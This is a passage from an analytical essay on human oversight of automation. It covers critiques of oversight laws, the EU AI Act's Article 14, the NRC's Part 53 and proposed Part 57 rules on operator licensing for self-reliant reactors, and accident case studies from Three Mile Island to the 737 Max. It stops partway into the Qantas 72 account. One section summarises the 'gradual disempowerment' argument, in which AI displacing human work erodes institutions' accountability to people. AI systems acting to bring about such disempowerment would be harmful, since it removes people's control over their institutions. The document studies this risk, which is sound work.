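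Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He found little evidence that people could do what any of these policies expected of them. Police officers in London, for example, judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. American judges often departed from the advice of risk-assessment software, but typically in ways that made outcomes worse.

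In Green's view, this makes the policies worse than useless. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm because a person will check it, and then blame that person when it fails. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm a "second opinion" that staff would review. A power company could similarly justify an AI tool by its superior performance and reassure the regulator that a licensed operator approves its recommendations. Both claims can be true, but the approval adds little safety if the operator has no independent way to judge the recommendations.

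Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then review the agency's case. In a control room, showing that people can oversee the algorithm could mean testing licensed crews on a simulator while the AI tool makes realistic mistakes.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

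The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue despite other evidence.

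Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. This would cover some tools in grid control rooms, but probably not every program that advises an operator. Aircraft fall under the EU's separate civil aviation regulation, which lawmakers must bring into line with the Act's requirements.

None of this is binding yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until six months after it confirmed that technical standards or guidance were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 (CMS, *Digital omnibus on AI*). The final amendment set the date at 2 December 2027, whether or not the standards are ready, and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into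 regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to finish the standards that will show companies how to comply.

Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the Act as an example of how not to regulate. The draft required developers to make oversight possible, but organisations using the AI only had to follow the developer's instructions. It made nobody responsible for the person and the machine as a combined system. It did not require those organisations to train the overseer, prevent fatigue, or give the overseer internal authority. Crootof and colleagues feared that piling expectations on the overseer could overload them or set them up for blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) raises a similar concern about EU and UK law. It argues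 that oversight arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control and that the law should avoid making the overseer a scapegoat.

The final Act fixed some of this. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the Act sets no exam for them, requires no simulator practice and does not guarantee them enough time to make a decision.

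A grid operator could understand an AI tool's limits, know about automation bias and have a button to switch the tool off, yet approve all its recommendations because it is nearly always right. This arrangement could fully comply with Article 14. If the operator did press the button, they would have to run the grid without the tool. The button's usefulness therefore depends on how well the operator can do the job unaided, an ability that Bainbridge expected automation to erode.

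### Institutions that keep their human form

The broadest version of the argument concerns whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. As AI replaces human work, institutions lose this reason to respond to people, even if no AI system tries to seize power. The outward forms of government can survive this change. For instance, politicians might still pass laws while relying on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

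Management has a reason to listen to licensed operators' objections when the plant depends on their skill. Once automation does nearly all the work, management loses little by ignoring them. Licensing rules only partly counteract this, because they require a licence holder to be present but don't make the plant depend on that person's judgment. A more compliant licence holder would satisfy the rules just as well.

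Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight among their possible remedies, but expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more efficiency a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that keep such rules may fall behind those that do not. They also predict that companies and workers will invest less in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. If so, operator training could decline before the automation is ready.

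This argument is based on incentives and historical analogies, not on a study of control rooms. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios such as this one, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument also depends on competition, which is weaker in some licensed industries than in others. Airlines compete fiercely, but a transmission company usually has a monopoly in its area, so it cannot lose customers to a rival with fewer operators.

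### How defenders of licensing reply

Defenders of licensing can object that most of this evidence concerns people who lack the training licensed operators receive. The overseers Green discusses are mainly judges, police officers and welfare staff. Few of them had to pass a test on how the algorithm fails or practise handling its failures, whereas reactor operators and pilots are selected, examined and drilled for that.

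Reactor operators also get more feedback than judges. An operator who doubts a reading can compare it with other instruments and watch how the plant responds, whereas a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Bainbridge held that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and operators get more of both than most of the people in Green's survey.

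The law also gives licensed operators some protection when they refuse. Crootof and colleagues contrast the formal and real freedom of American doctors who consult an algorithm that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. The company behind it insists that the doctor decides, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. Captains in an emergency and nuclear workers who refuse to break the law have more legal protection than these doctors.

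Green accepts that better training and design could improve oversight, and mentions experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. But he cites research showing that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and that experts are susceptible too. Trainees also expect something to go wrong in almost every simulator session, while on a real shift it almost never does. This matters for the override calculation, because a crew that catches 80 per cent of errors in the simulator may catch far fewer at work.

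Crootof and colleagues are more positive, presenting nuclear power and railways as examples of successful regulation of people and machines together. But they mostly praise the design of the workplace. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required certain applicants for reactor construction permits to design control rooms around what people can perceive and do. US railway rules require designers of train control systems to keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time. The nuclear rules set no comparable minimum.

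Bainbridge's own remedies resemble what licensing already provides. She recommended letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if manual operation was impractical. Because nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, she wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. She also thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might need the greatest investment in training. A company that bought the automation to save money has little reason to make that investment unless a regulator requires it.

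## The view that safety should rest on design, not on the operator

Bainbridge wanted companies to keep training operators for the rare occasions when automation fails. Many reactor developers would rather build plants that stay safe on those occasions whatever the operators do. They argue that it then makes little difference whether an operator is alert, skilled or even present, and that heavy licensing adds cost without protecting anyone.

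The NRC has accepted a version of this argument in 10 CFR Part 53, its new rules for advanced reactors, which took effect on 29 April 2026, according to slides from the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association. Developers can still choose to apply under the older rules in Parts 50 and 52, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). The NRC promoted the new rules as making licensing "faster, simpler, and more cost-effective" while still putting safety first.

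### Why some reactors may not need an operator

A safe reactor has to be able to stop its chain reaction, get rid of its heat and keep radioactive material inside. Some designs rely on physical effects for much of this. For example, as uranium fuel heats up, it absorbs more neutrons without splitting, which slows the chain reaction with no need for a sensor, a computer or a person.

Heat is the harder problem because the fuel's radioactive decay continues after the chain reaction stops. A standard approximation for the remaining heat, as a share of full power, is

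*P*(*t*) / *P*₀ ≈ 0.0622 × [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)],

where *t* is the number of seconds since shutdown and *T* is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. After a year of operation, this gives about 6 per cent one second after shutdown, 1 per cent after an hour and 0.4 per cent after a day. In a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 1 per cent is 30 megawatts, and the plant needs pumps or a big reserve of water to carry it away. In a 10-megawatt microreactor it is 100 kilowatts, which a designer can arrange to lose through the vessel wall to the surrounding air.

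Engineers tested the idea in April 1986 on EBR-II, a small sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho. They disabled the automatic shutdown and cut power to the coolant pumps while the reactor was at full power. The reactor heated up, the chain reaction died away and the temperature settled without damaging the fuel. Later that day they stopped the plant from removing the reactor's heat, and the reactor again shut itself down. These tests are good evidence for that design, but a reactor with different fuel or coolant needs its own tests.

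Designers also want to protect the plant from its operators. The crew at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling, which they could not have done without a control for it.

The economic argument is strongest for small reactors. Traditional licensing assumes large plants built one at a time, while companies plan to make microreactors in factories and deploy them in fleets, according to the law firm Orrick's *NRC Proposes New Framework to Enable High-Volume Microreactor Deployment* (2026). Under the traditional rules, a plant with one running reactor needs four licensed people per shift. Covering every shift takes about five crews, or 20 people. If each person costs $200,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, the annual bill is $4 million. For a plant that runs 95 per cent of the time, this adds about 50 cents per megawatt-hour if its capacity is 1,000 megawatts, but about $96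 if its capacity is 5 megawatts, which is more than electricity usually sells for on American wholesale markets.

### The five criteria

Part 53 divides plants into two classes. At an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility", operators have some part in limiting the harm from accidents. At a "self-reliant-mitigation facility", safety does not depend on them. eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets five criteria for the self-reliant class, and the NRC must find that a design meets all of them:

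1. The plant meets its basic safety criteria, including the radiation dose limits for accidents, without relying on human action.
2. The risk analysis shows that the plant can handle every event analysed without human action.
3. The analysis that divides work between people and machines gives people no function that safety requires.
4. No credible human error can disable the safety features, and nobody has to operate anything by hand when equipment fails.
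5. The plant has adequate layers of protection, known as defence in depth, without any "important human actions".

The fourth criterion is stricter than a requirement for passive cooling. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which could cool the reactor by natural circulation, without pumps. Operators had been opening and closing its valves by hand to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly. When the tsunami cut the power, the valves were largely closed, and for hours the staff did not realise how little the condenser was cooling the reactor. A plant with that arrangement would have difficulty meeting the criterion.

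In March, the NRC (2026) published its replies to 915 public comments on Part 53, and several concern these criteria. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted a time limit under which a plant would qualify if it needed no operator for seven days, or perhaps 72 hours. It warned that few plants would otherwise qualify. The NRC refused because a plant must reach a safe end state without human help, and an arbitrary number of days would not show that it can.

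The NRC relaxed the fifth criterion. Its earlier wording seemed to rule out human action in any layer of protection, which one commenter called "excessive and likely impractical to achieve". The final wording lets operators contribute to defence in depth as long as it does not depend on them.

All five criteria depend on analysts having thought of the right accidents. Romney Duffey, a commenter, objected that risk analysis is limited and never covers every scenario. The NRC replied that it would judge each application individually, which does not really answer him. Elsewhere in its replies, it defended a requirement that operators be able to reach someone with engineering expertise, normally a four-year technical degree, if they face a situation their training and procedures do not cover. That person may be off-site. The NRC evidently expects some surprises even at plants that meet all the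 criteria.

### A licence without an application

At a plant that depends on its operators, each operator or senior operator still applies to the NRC for a licence. At a self-reliant plant, "generally licensed reactor operators" run the controls. The rule itself licenses anyone who works in the right job and has completed the owner's training and examination programme.

| | Traditional plant | Part 53 plant that relies on operators | Part 53 self-reliant plant |
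|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a licence | Individual application to the NRC | Individual application to the NRC | Automatic after the owner's programme |
| First exam | NRC approves each exam and runs the operating test | NRC approves each exam; the owner may run and grade it | NRC approves the exam process; the owner does the rest |
| Later exams | Operating test every year, written exam at least every two years | At least every two years | At intervals the owner proposes |
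| Medical requirements | Yes | Yes | None, but operators must meet the general fitness-for-duty rules and some extra ones |
| Crew size | Minimum set in the rules | Set in a plan the NRC approves | Set in a plan the NRC approves |

Generally licensed operators still have to pass exams, stay proficient and be fit for duty. The owner has to base their training on an analysis of the job and report their names to the NRC every year. The NRC can suspend one person's licence without affecting the others. Generally licensed operators may also direct other operators, which only senior operators can do at plants with individually licensed operators. They can maintain their proficiency entirely on a simulator, which individually licensed operators can't do.

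One commenter wanted to train these operators under the same rules as maintenance workers and other plant staff, whose training needs no NRC approval. Another, Hybrid Power Technologies, wanted the NRC to accept owners' certifications of their operators. The NRC rejected both ideas. It said the Atomic Energy Act requires it to set uniform conditions for licensing operators, and that letting each company create its own certification process would break the law.

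In practice, the NRC's approach comes fairly close to self-certification. The owner selects the candidates, teaches them, writes the exam and decides who has passed. The NRC approves the programme beforehand and inspects it afterwards, which could catch a bad programme but is less likely to catch one unqualified person in a good one.

The NRC estimated that using generally licensed operators would save a plant about $2 million. If that is the total over the plant's life, and an accident would cost $10 billion, fuller licensing would be worth the money only if it reduced the lifetime chance of an accident by at least 1 in 5,000. At a plant where the chance was already 1 in 100,000, licensing could not reduce it by that much. This is the best argument for the lighter licence, but it assumes that the risk estimate is right.

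The crew in the microreactor example costs twice the $2 million every year, so a developer has much more to gain from putting fewer people on shift than from making it easier to license them.

### New York's objection

New York State objected that the new type of operator would not hold an NRC licence. It said these operators should have the same kind of licence as other reactor operators and similar medical checks.

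The NRC said that operators of self-reliant plants do hold a licence, although the agency does not issue one to each person. It said they do not need medical checks comparable to those for other operators because they have no part in keeping the plant safe, and that this also justifies lighter oversight.

The reply is right about the law, but it depends on the NRC having classified the plant correctly. If the analysis has missed an accident in which the operator matters, a less thoroughly vetted operator would have to handle it. New York's concern is therefore reasonable as a precaution against mistakes in the design review, though a medical exam would do little to correct them.

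The state also complained that plant-specific staffing plans would be hard for outsiders to follow. The NRC replied that the plans will be public. But under Part 53, outsiders will have to find and understand a separate plan for each plant, whereas the traditional crew sizes are all in one table.

### Letting software refuse a demand for power

Load following means changing a plant's output to match demand. Under Part 53 the term applies only when the plant does this automatically, for instance in response to a signal from the grid. A change that an operator makes by hand counts as normal operation.

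eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* allows load following if at least one of three safeguards can immediately refuse a demand that could threaten safe operation or that the equipment cannot meet at the time. The safeguards are a protection system set to act earlier than the reactor's ordinary protection, an automated control system, and a licensed operator. The automated control system can therefore be the only safeguard.

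Suppose a reactor is supplying a data centre, and the data centre's software requests an increase from 8 to 10 megawatts while one of the reactor's coolant circulators is out of service. The reactor's control system could detect the problem and reject the request, or fail to detect it and raise the power, in either case without an operator knowing.

During load following, paragraph (f) of the same section also suspends Part 53's usual requirement that a licensed operator monitor the plant while people operate equipment that could indirectly affect its power. The suspension applies to both classes of plant, so even a plant that needs operators to deal with accidents may change its power without a licensed operator checking the changes.

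Traditional rules give a licensed person the power to refuse an unsafe change, but for load following the NRC has given that power to software. Paragraph (f) does not require the software that refuses unsafe demands to be separate from the software that carries out the others, so a single error could make the system accept an unsafe demand and act on it. The risk is smaller than it may sound, because the reactor still has its ordinary protection system and load following should stay within the plant's normal range.

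### Whether anyone has to be there

Unlike the traditional rules, Part 53 has no general requirement that someone always be present. The NRC says that a self-reliant plant "may or may not be continuously staffed", and that continuous staffing at the other class of plant depends on the approved staffing plan. An owner must follow its plan, but the NRC can approve one that doesn't keep anyone at the controls.

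Some designers want to combine the operator's job with other work around the site. The NRC noted that such an operator might be away from the control room and unable to hear the alarms, so it will review the whole job as well as the screens. It rejected Hybrid Power Technologies' suggestion that every shift have one manager with authority over all operations, calling the idea "overly restrictive".

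A few duties still require a licensed person. Except at reactors that refuel while running, the eCFR requires a licensed person to directly supervise fuel loading and other changes to the core, and the owner may not give that person other duties at the time. The traditional rule on emergency departures from licence conditions also applies, but at a self-reliant plant a generally licensed operator can approve the departure.

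The NRC's draft rule required that operators at self-reliant plants be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they were working, but it did not require this at plants that depend on their operators. A commenter noticed that operators at plants of the second kind might work off-site without a shutdown control, so the final rule requires that licensed operators at both kinds of plant be able to shut the reactor down immediately.

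These provisions are slightly inconsistent with the claim that operators at self-reliant plants do not matter for safety, because operators who never mattered would not need an emergency shutdown control or the authority to set aside licence conditions. The NRC seems to want a person available in case the design is wrong, without letting a developer count on that person when proving that the plant is safe. But an operator can use the shutdown control only after noticing a problem, and Part 53 does not ensure that anyone is watching.

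Unlicensed staff may get a larger role too. In a comment, one developer described a plant where an unlicensed person would select a "state" or "mode" and the control system would do the rest. The NRC said this might be permissible if the person does not operate the controls and a licensed operator monitors the plant during any action that could affect the chain reaction. Choosing the mode would then not legally count as operating the reactor, even though it determines what the reactor does.

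### Microreactors and Part 57

On 1 May 2026 the NRC proposed another set of rules, Part 57, for microreactors and other plants with comparably low risks. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) describes reactors that produce between a few kilowatts and several tens of megawatts, for places such as remote communities and military bases. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, the NRC would consider six attributes when deciding whether a design belongs in this group: control of the chain reaction, heat removal, retention of radioactive material, shielding, control of releases, and security. Operator quality is not one of the six, and the proposal covers operators separately.

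NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the agency was designing its new frameworks for "safety, scale, and speed", according to Nuclear News' *NRC introduces microreactor regulatory framework* (2026). The NRC hopes to issue operating licences within six to 12 months of accepting an application. It estimates that the microreactor rule would save the industry and the agency $3.76 billion to $11.84 billion, depending on the discount rate applied to future savings.

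Part 57 allows for staff who work far from the reactor. Owners would have to explain how their fitness-for-duty programme applies to people at the site and at "any remote facility". A supervisor could assess a tired worker through an electronic link, as long as a trained person was physically with the worker.

Remote operation would let one person run several reactors, which Part 53 already allows. When the Nuclear Energy Institute asked for a way to run scattered plants from one control centre, the NRC replied that an operator can hold a licence for all of an owner's comparable reactors, even at different sites, and amended the rule to make this clearer. The FAA gives pilots type ratings for an aircraft model regardless of the owner, but the NRC refused to license reactor operators this way because training and procedures differ between companies.

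An operator responsible for ten reactors, each needing an hour of attention every 1,000 hours, would be busy only about 1 per cent of the time. But a storm, a cyberattack or a faulty software update could make all ten need attention within minutes, and might also cut the link to the control centre. Developers can reply that the reactors would wait in a safe state until someone was free, but that is a good answer only if the plant meets the self-reliant criteria.

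A fully autonomous reactor would start up, change power and shut down by itself. The NRC says that licensing depends on whether safe operation relies on the operator, "not how autonomous the facility is". A highly automated plant could therefore still need individually licensed operators, while a simple one with little automation might not.

Operator training is likely to be a point of dispute. If the final rule let microreactor owners train operators without NRC approval, the agency would have trouble reconciling this with its position in March that it must approve such training to ensure uniform licensing conditions.

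Executive Order 14300, the May 2025 order to overhaul the NRC's regulations, required a final Part 57 by 23 November 2026. The NRC had evidently not finished it by 22 October, when Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations since the president ordered faster reviews. There was still no sign of the final rule in early December.

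### Other changes under the executive order

The order has affected operators mostly indirectly. It directs the NRC to create a process for licensing microreactors in large numbers and to consider general licences for reactors or their components, but these licences would cover the equipment rather than its operators.

On 1 July, the NRC (2026) announced a much larger package, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It would change Part 50 and several other parts of the regulations, but not Part 55, which contains the traditional operator licensing rules. The NRC's list of major changes does not include control-room crews, so this proposal probably leaves the minimum crew sizes in section 50.54(m) in place. The September proposal that gHale reported would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants. It is meant to remove outdated requirements and make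 the rules more flexible, so it could still affect crew sizes.

The July package could still affect the argument for relying on design, because the regulator has more reason to check a plant's design and parts carefully if safety depends on the design and not on the operators. The package would loosen some quality assurance requirements and, where appropriate, remove NRC oversight of companies that supply parts and services to nuclear plants. Part 57 would let applicants propose their own definitions of terms such as "safety-related".

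A letter of 18 September published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) raised a similar worry about the whole overhaul, asking whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect on safety of its 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. Each change may be reasonable if the other protections stay in place, but several of those protections are changing at once.

Some new reactors will start out outside the NRC's operator licensing system. The Energy Department can authorise reactors built for its own programmes, and section 107 covers only plants that the NRC licenses. At the department's reactors, the contractor that runs the plant has traditionally trained and certified the operators under the department's orders. In October 2026 the NRC made it easier for companies to reuse an Energy Department or War Department authorisation when they apply for a commercial licence.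 The change applies to the reactor's design, but a commercial plant would still need operators licensed under the NRC's rules, even if its safety case drew on experience with a crew that the NRC had never examined.

### Physics and software

Developers can remove the operator's safety role by using a reactor that physically settles into a safe state or software that does what an operator would have done. These approaches are quite different, but Part 53 puts both kinds of plant in the same class if they meet the five criteria.

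Under the NRC's fourth criterion, a plant may comply by using equipment that works through "inherent characteristics" or has "engineered protections against human failures". Tom Gurdziel, a frequent commenter, wanted to add "digital software/controls" to the list. The NRC refused because the criterion is meant to ensure "highly robust mechanisms". But when Duffey asked whether a plant had to be fully automated to avoid relying on people, the agency said that applicants could meet the criteria through automation, inherent characteristics or some other method. So software does not qualify by default, but an applicant may try to show that a particular system is robust enough.

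If safety rests on design, it depends heavily on the judgment of the NRC's reviewers. Hot fuel slows the chain reaction whether or not a sensor is working, and a hacker cannot switch the effect off. Software, by contrast, needs correct measurements, electricity and instructions that cover the situation. A second computer can guard against broken hardware, but it does little against a programming error that both computers share.

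Suppose each of two computers fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail together about once in a million demands. If one failure in 20 affects both, they fail together about once in 20,000. If all the failures come from the same programming error, the second computer adds no protection. This happened on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, when the main and backup guidance computers ran the same software and failed for the same reason within a fraction of a second. A person is useful in such cases because people usually fail for different reasons than software does.

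Reactors have relied on automatic protection systems for decades, so software and electronics can be acceptable grounds for reducing the operator's role. Regulators can test those fixed-rule systems far more thoroughly than a learned AI system, but the five criteria do not distinguish between the two. An application to operate without individually licensed operators would be a much harder case if it relied on learned software than if it relied on tests like those at EBR-II.

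Passive designs are vulnerable to mistakes by the people who build them. In its explanation of Part 57, the NRC gives the example of a fusible link inside a reactor, a part that melts at a set temperature and triggers a safety device. It may be impossible to inspect or test the link after the reactor is assembled. The NRC therefore wants drug and alcohol rules to cover the people who assemble reactors in factories. Unlike a control-room mistake, which affects one plant, a production-line mistake could be present in every reactor of the same model, and operators might have no way to discover it.

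Some reactors can shut down and cool themselves by physics alone, but airliners and power grids have no equivalent. An airliner has to stay under control until it lands, and a grid has to keep supply and demand in balance second by second. Any proposal to do without a pilot or a system operator therefore has to rely on software.

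## Can a licensed person notice and correct a machine's error in time?

Where safety still depends on software, the usual backup is a licensed person who can step in when it fails. That person has to notice the fault, work out what is wrong, and act before the damage becomes irreversible. Accident investigations show how long this took and what the crew could see at the time.

### Hours to act, but the wrong picture

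At Three Mile Island the emergency cooling worked, and the operators overrode it. The accident began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), in *The Need For Change*, reconstructed what followed:

- **8 seconds:** The protection system shut down the reactor. A relief valve had already opened to let off pressure.
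- **13 seconds:** The valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A panel light showed only that the valve's power was off, and the operators assumed it had shut.
- **2 minutes:** Two emergency pumps started automatically and sent about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the cooling system.
- **About 5 minutes:** An operator turned off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.
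- **2 hours 22 minutes:** The operators closed a backup valve, which stopped the leak. By then, the top of the core was out of the water.

The NRC had licensed all four men who handled the first hours of the accident at Three Mile Island. They had been trained to watch the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and never to let the system fill completely. As water in the reactor boiled, steam pushed more water into the pressuriser, so its level rose even though the core was losing water. The operators therefore thought the reactor had too much water.

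The crew had other evidence that the valve was open. Pressure was falling, and the drain pipe below the valve reached 285°F, when one emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign of an open valve. At 4:11 an alarm indicated that water was collecting in the bottom of the containment building. The crew explained away some of these signs and missed the meaning of others. For instance, they were used to a hot pipe because the valve had been leaking slightly for some time. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and one operator later said he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

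Accounts differ on who thought of closing the backup valve. Shortly after 6 a.m., the reactor manufacturer's site representative asked on a conference call whether it was shut. One operator credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also said the crew had simply run out of ideas. If the idea came from the representative or the supervisor, it came from someone who had not spent two hours believing the crew's explanation.

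The accident would have stayed minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps on, but the President's Commission also called their training "greatly deficient" and concluded that an accident like this was bound to happen eventually. Thirteen months earlier, an engineer at the manufacturer had warned that operators might turn off emergency cooling, as a crew had done in a similar incident, but no new instructions reached the plants. An NRC official said people at the agency saw the operator as "a force for good", so leaving operators out of a safety analysis seemed cautious.

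The reforms that followed gave operators better information and reduced the need for a correct diagnosis. The NRC required instruments that show how close the cooling water is to boiling, and an adviser with engineering training on each shift. Plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, before they knew the cause. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and raise training standards, and simulators of individual plants became standard. No US commercial reactor has melted down since, but equipment also improved over the same period, so this record can't be attributed to operator training alone.

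Grid operators in Ohio also had plenty of time on 14 August 2003. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* traces the start of the blackout to the control room of a utility called FirstEnergy:

- **14:14:** The alarm software stalled. Nothing told the operators that it had stopped working.
- **14:32:** A neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned to say that a line between the two companies had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm and dismissed the report.
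- **14:41 and 14:54:** The main alarm server failed, and then its backup. Automatic messages alerted the IT staff, who did not tell the operators.
- **15:05 to 15:41:** Three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut off, one after another.
- **15:42:** An operator told the IT staff that the alarms were not working.
- **About 16:06:** The cascade began. It cut power to about 50 million people.

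The rest of the control system was still collecting correct measurements. The operators could have found the failed lines by checking their screens one by one, but they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. FirstEnergy's field staff, the regional coordinator, a nuclear plant and AEP all phoned with clues. The operators discounted them because they conflicted with what the control system seemed to show.

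The backups were less independent than they looked. The alarm program was still stalled when it transferred to the backup server, and it made that server fail too. The regional coordinator had its own program for detecting dangerous conditions, but an analyst had turned off its automatic trigger to fix a problem and gone to lunch without turning it back on.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the task force concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off part of its system around Cleveland. The operators had the time and authority to do so but did not know they needed to. Since 2018, a NERC standard has required companies to have a monitor that alerts operators when the alarm processor fails.

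In both accidents, correct information reached the control room from a source the fault had not affected, but licensed or certified people rejected it because it did not fit what they already believed. More time would have helped only if something had made them reconsider.

### A sudden handover

The crew of Air France 447 had much less time. The Airbus A330 was over the Atlantic on the night of 1 June 2009, with the captain on a rest break and two co-pilots at the controls, when ice probably blocked its speed sensors. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, gives this sequence:

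- **2:10:05:** The autopilot disconnected. One co-pilot took over and pulled the nose up.
- **2:10:16:** The other said that they had lost the speed readings.
- **2:10:36:** The left-hand speed display became correct again.
- **2:10:51:** A continuous stall warning began. The pilot flying increased thrust and kept pulling the nose up.
- **2:11:42:** The captain returned to the cockpit. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.
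- **2:14:28:** The aircraft hit the sea.

The continuous stall warning came 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. In a simulation by the investigators, the aircraft's pitch and altitude changed little if the pilot did nothing during the first part of this period. The aircraft was therefore not in immediate danger, and the crew only needed to hold it roughly steady until the speed readings came back, which took less than a minute on the left-hand side.

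Some of the displays made this harder. The flight director, a pair of bars that show a pilot where to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times. For ten seconds it was set for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute. Later the stall warning stopped because the aircraft was so deeply stalled that the computers rejected the sensor readings. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, which could have made the right action seem wrong.

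The BEA listed the conditions for expecting a crew to respond correctly to a sudden failure. The signs of the failure must be believable, strong enough to interrupt what the pilots are doing, and easy to link to the right procedure. Pilots must have practised the first actions until they are automatic, and nothing in the cockpit should suggest a different response. Licensing can ensure only that pilots have had the practice.

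Boeing assumed too much about pilots when it designed the 737 Max. The aircraft's MCAS system used one sensor at a time, and pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail if that sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing tested pilots' reactions by moving the tail in a simulator, but left out the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond immediately.

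On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook, falsely warning of a stall, and the speed and altitude displays on the two sides disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS, an automated system that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual, pushed the nose down for ten seconds. A pilot corrected it with a switch on the control wheel, but about five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS, but then retracted them. MCAS activated more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few activations, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

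By the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, the FAA had told pilots to turn off the motor that moves the tail if MCAS, an automatic flight control system, wrongly pushed the nose down. The Ethiopian crew did so, but by then it was not enough, because the aircraft was already badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling back on the controls to hold the nose up. The flight data suggest that they later turned the motor back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after their last correction, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

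A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that, years earlier, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Manufacturers could assume that pilots would react in about four seconds. Boeing justified classifying the fault as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", by citing the expected response of trained pilots. A licensed crew can therefore make a system less safe if its designers count on the crew to do something that real crews often cannot.

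### Faster than any operator

On 28 April 2025 all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, had 49 experts investigate, and its *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises their findings. The experts blamed a combination of factors, including grid oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and power stations that disconnected or quickly reduced their output. Rising voltage caused more generators to disconnect, which raised the voltage further.

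The first generators shut off at 12:32, and the cascade took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Most of the damage happened in the last half-minute. An operator could hardly have read the alarms in that time, let alone identified a kind of failure that had never before caused a blackout in Europe and arranged a response with power stations across Spain.

The operators had already damped two power oscillations across the grid, which began at 12:03 and 12:19, by reducing exports and switching lines back in. These steps fixed the problem the operators could see, but they also raised the voltage, which left the grid closer to a different problem.

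People could have made a difference earlier, for example by scheduling more power stations the day before to hold the voltage down. Once the cascade had started, it was too late for a certified operator to stop it, and only automatic equipment could have done so.

### Crews that brought the aircraft home

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330, flight 72, was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending false values. Two minutes later the flight control computers pitched the aircraft down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011).

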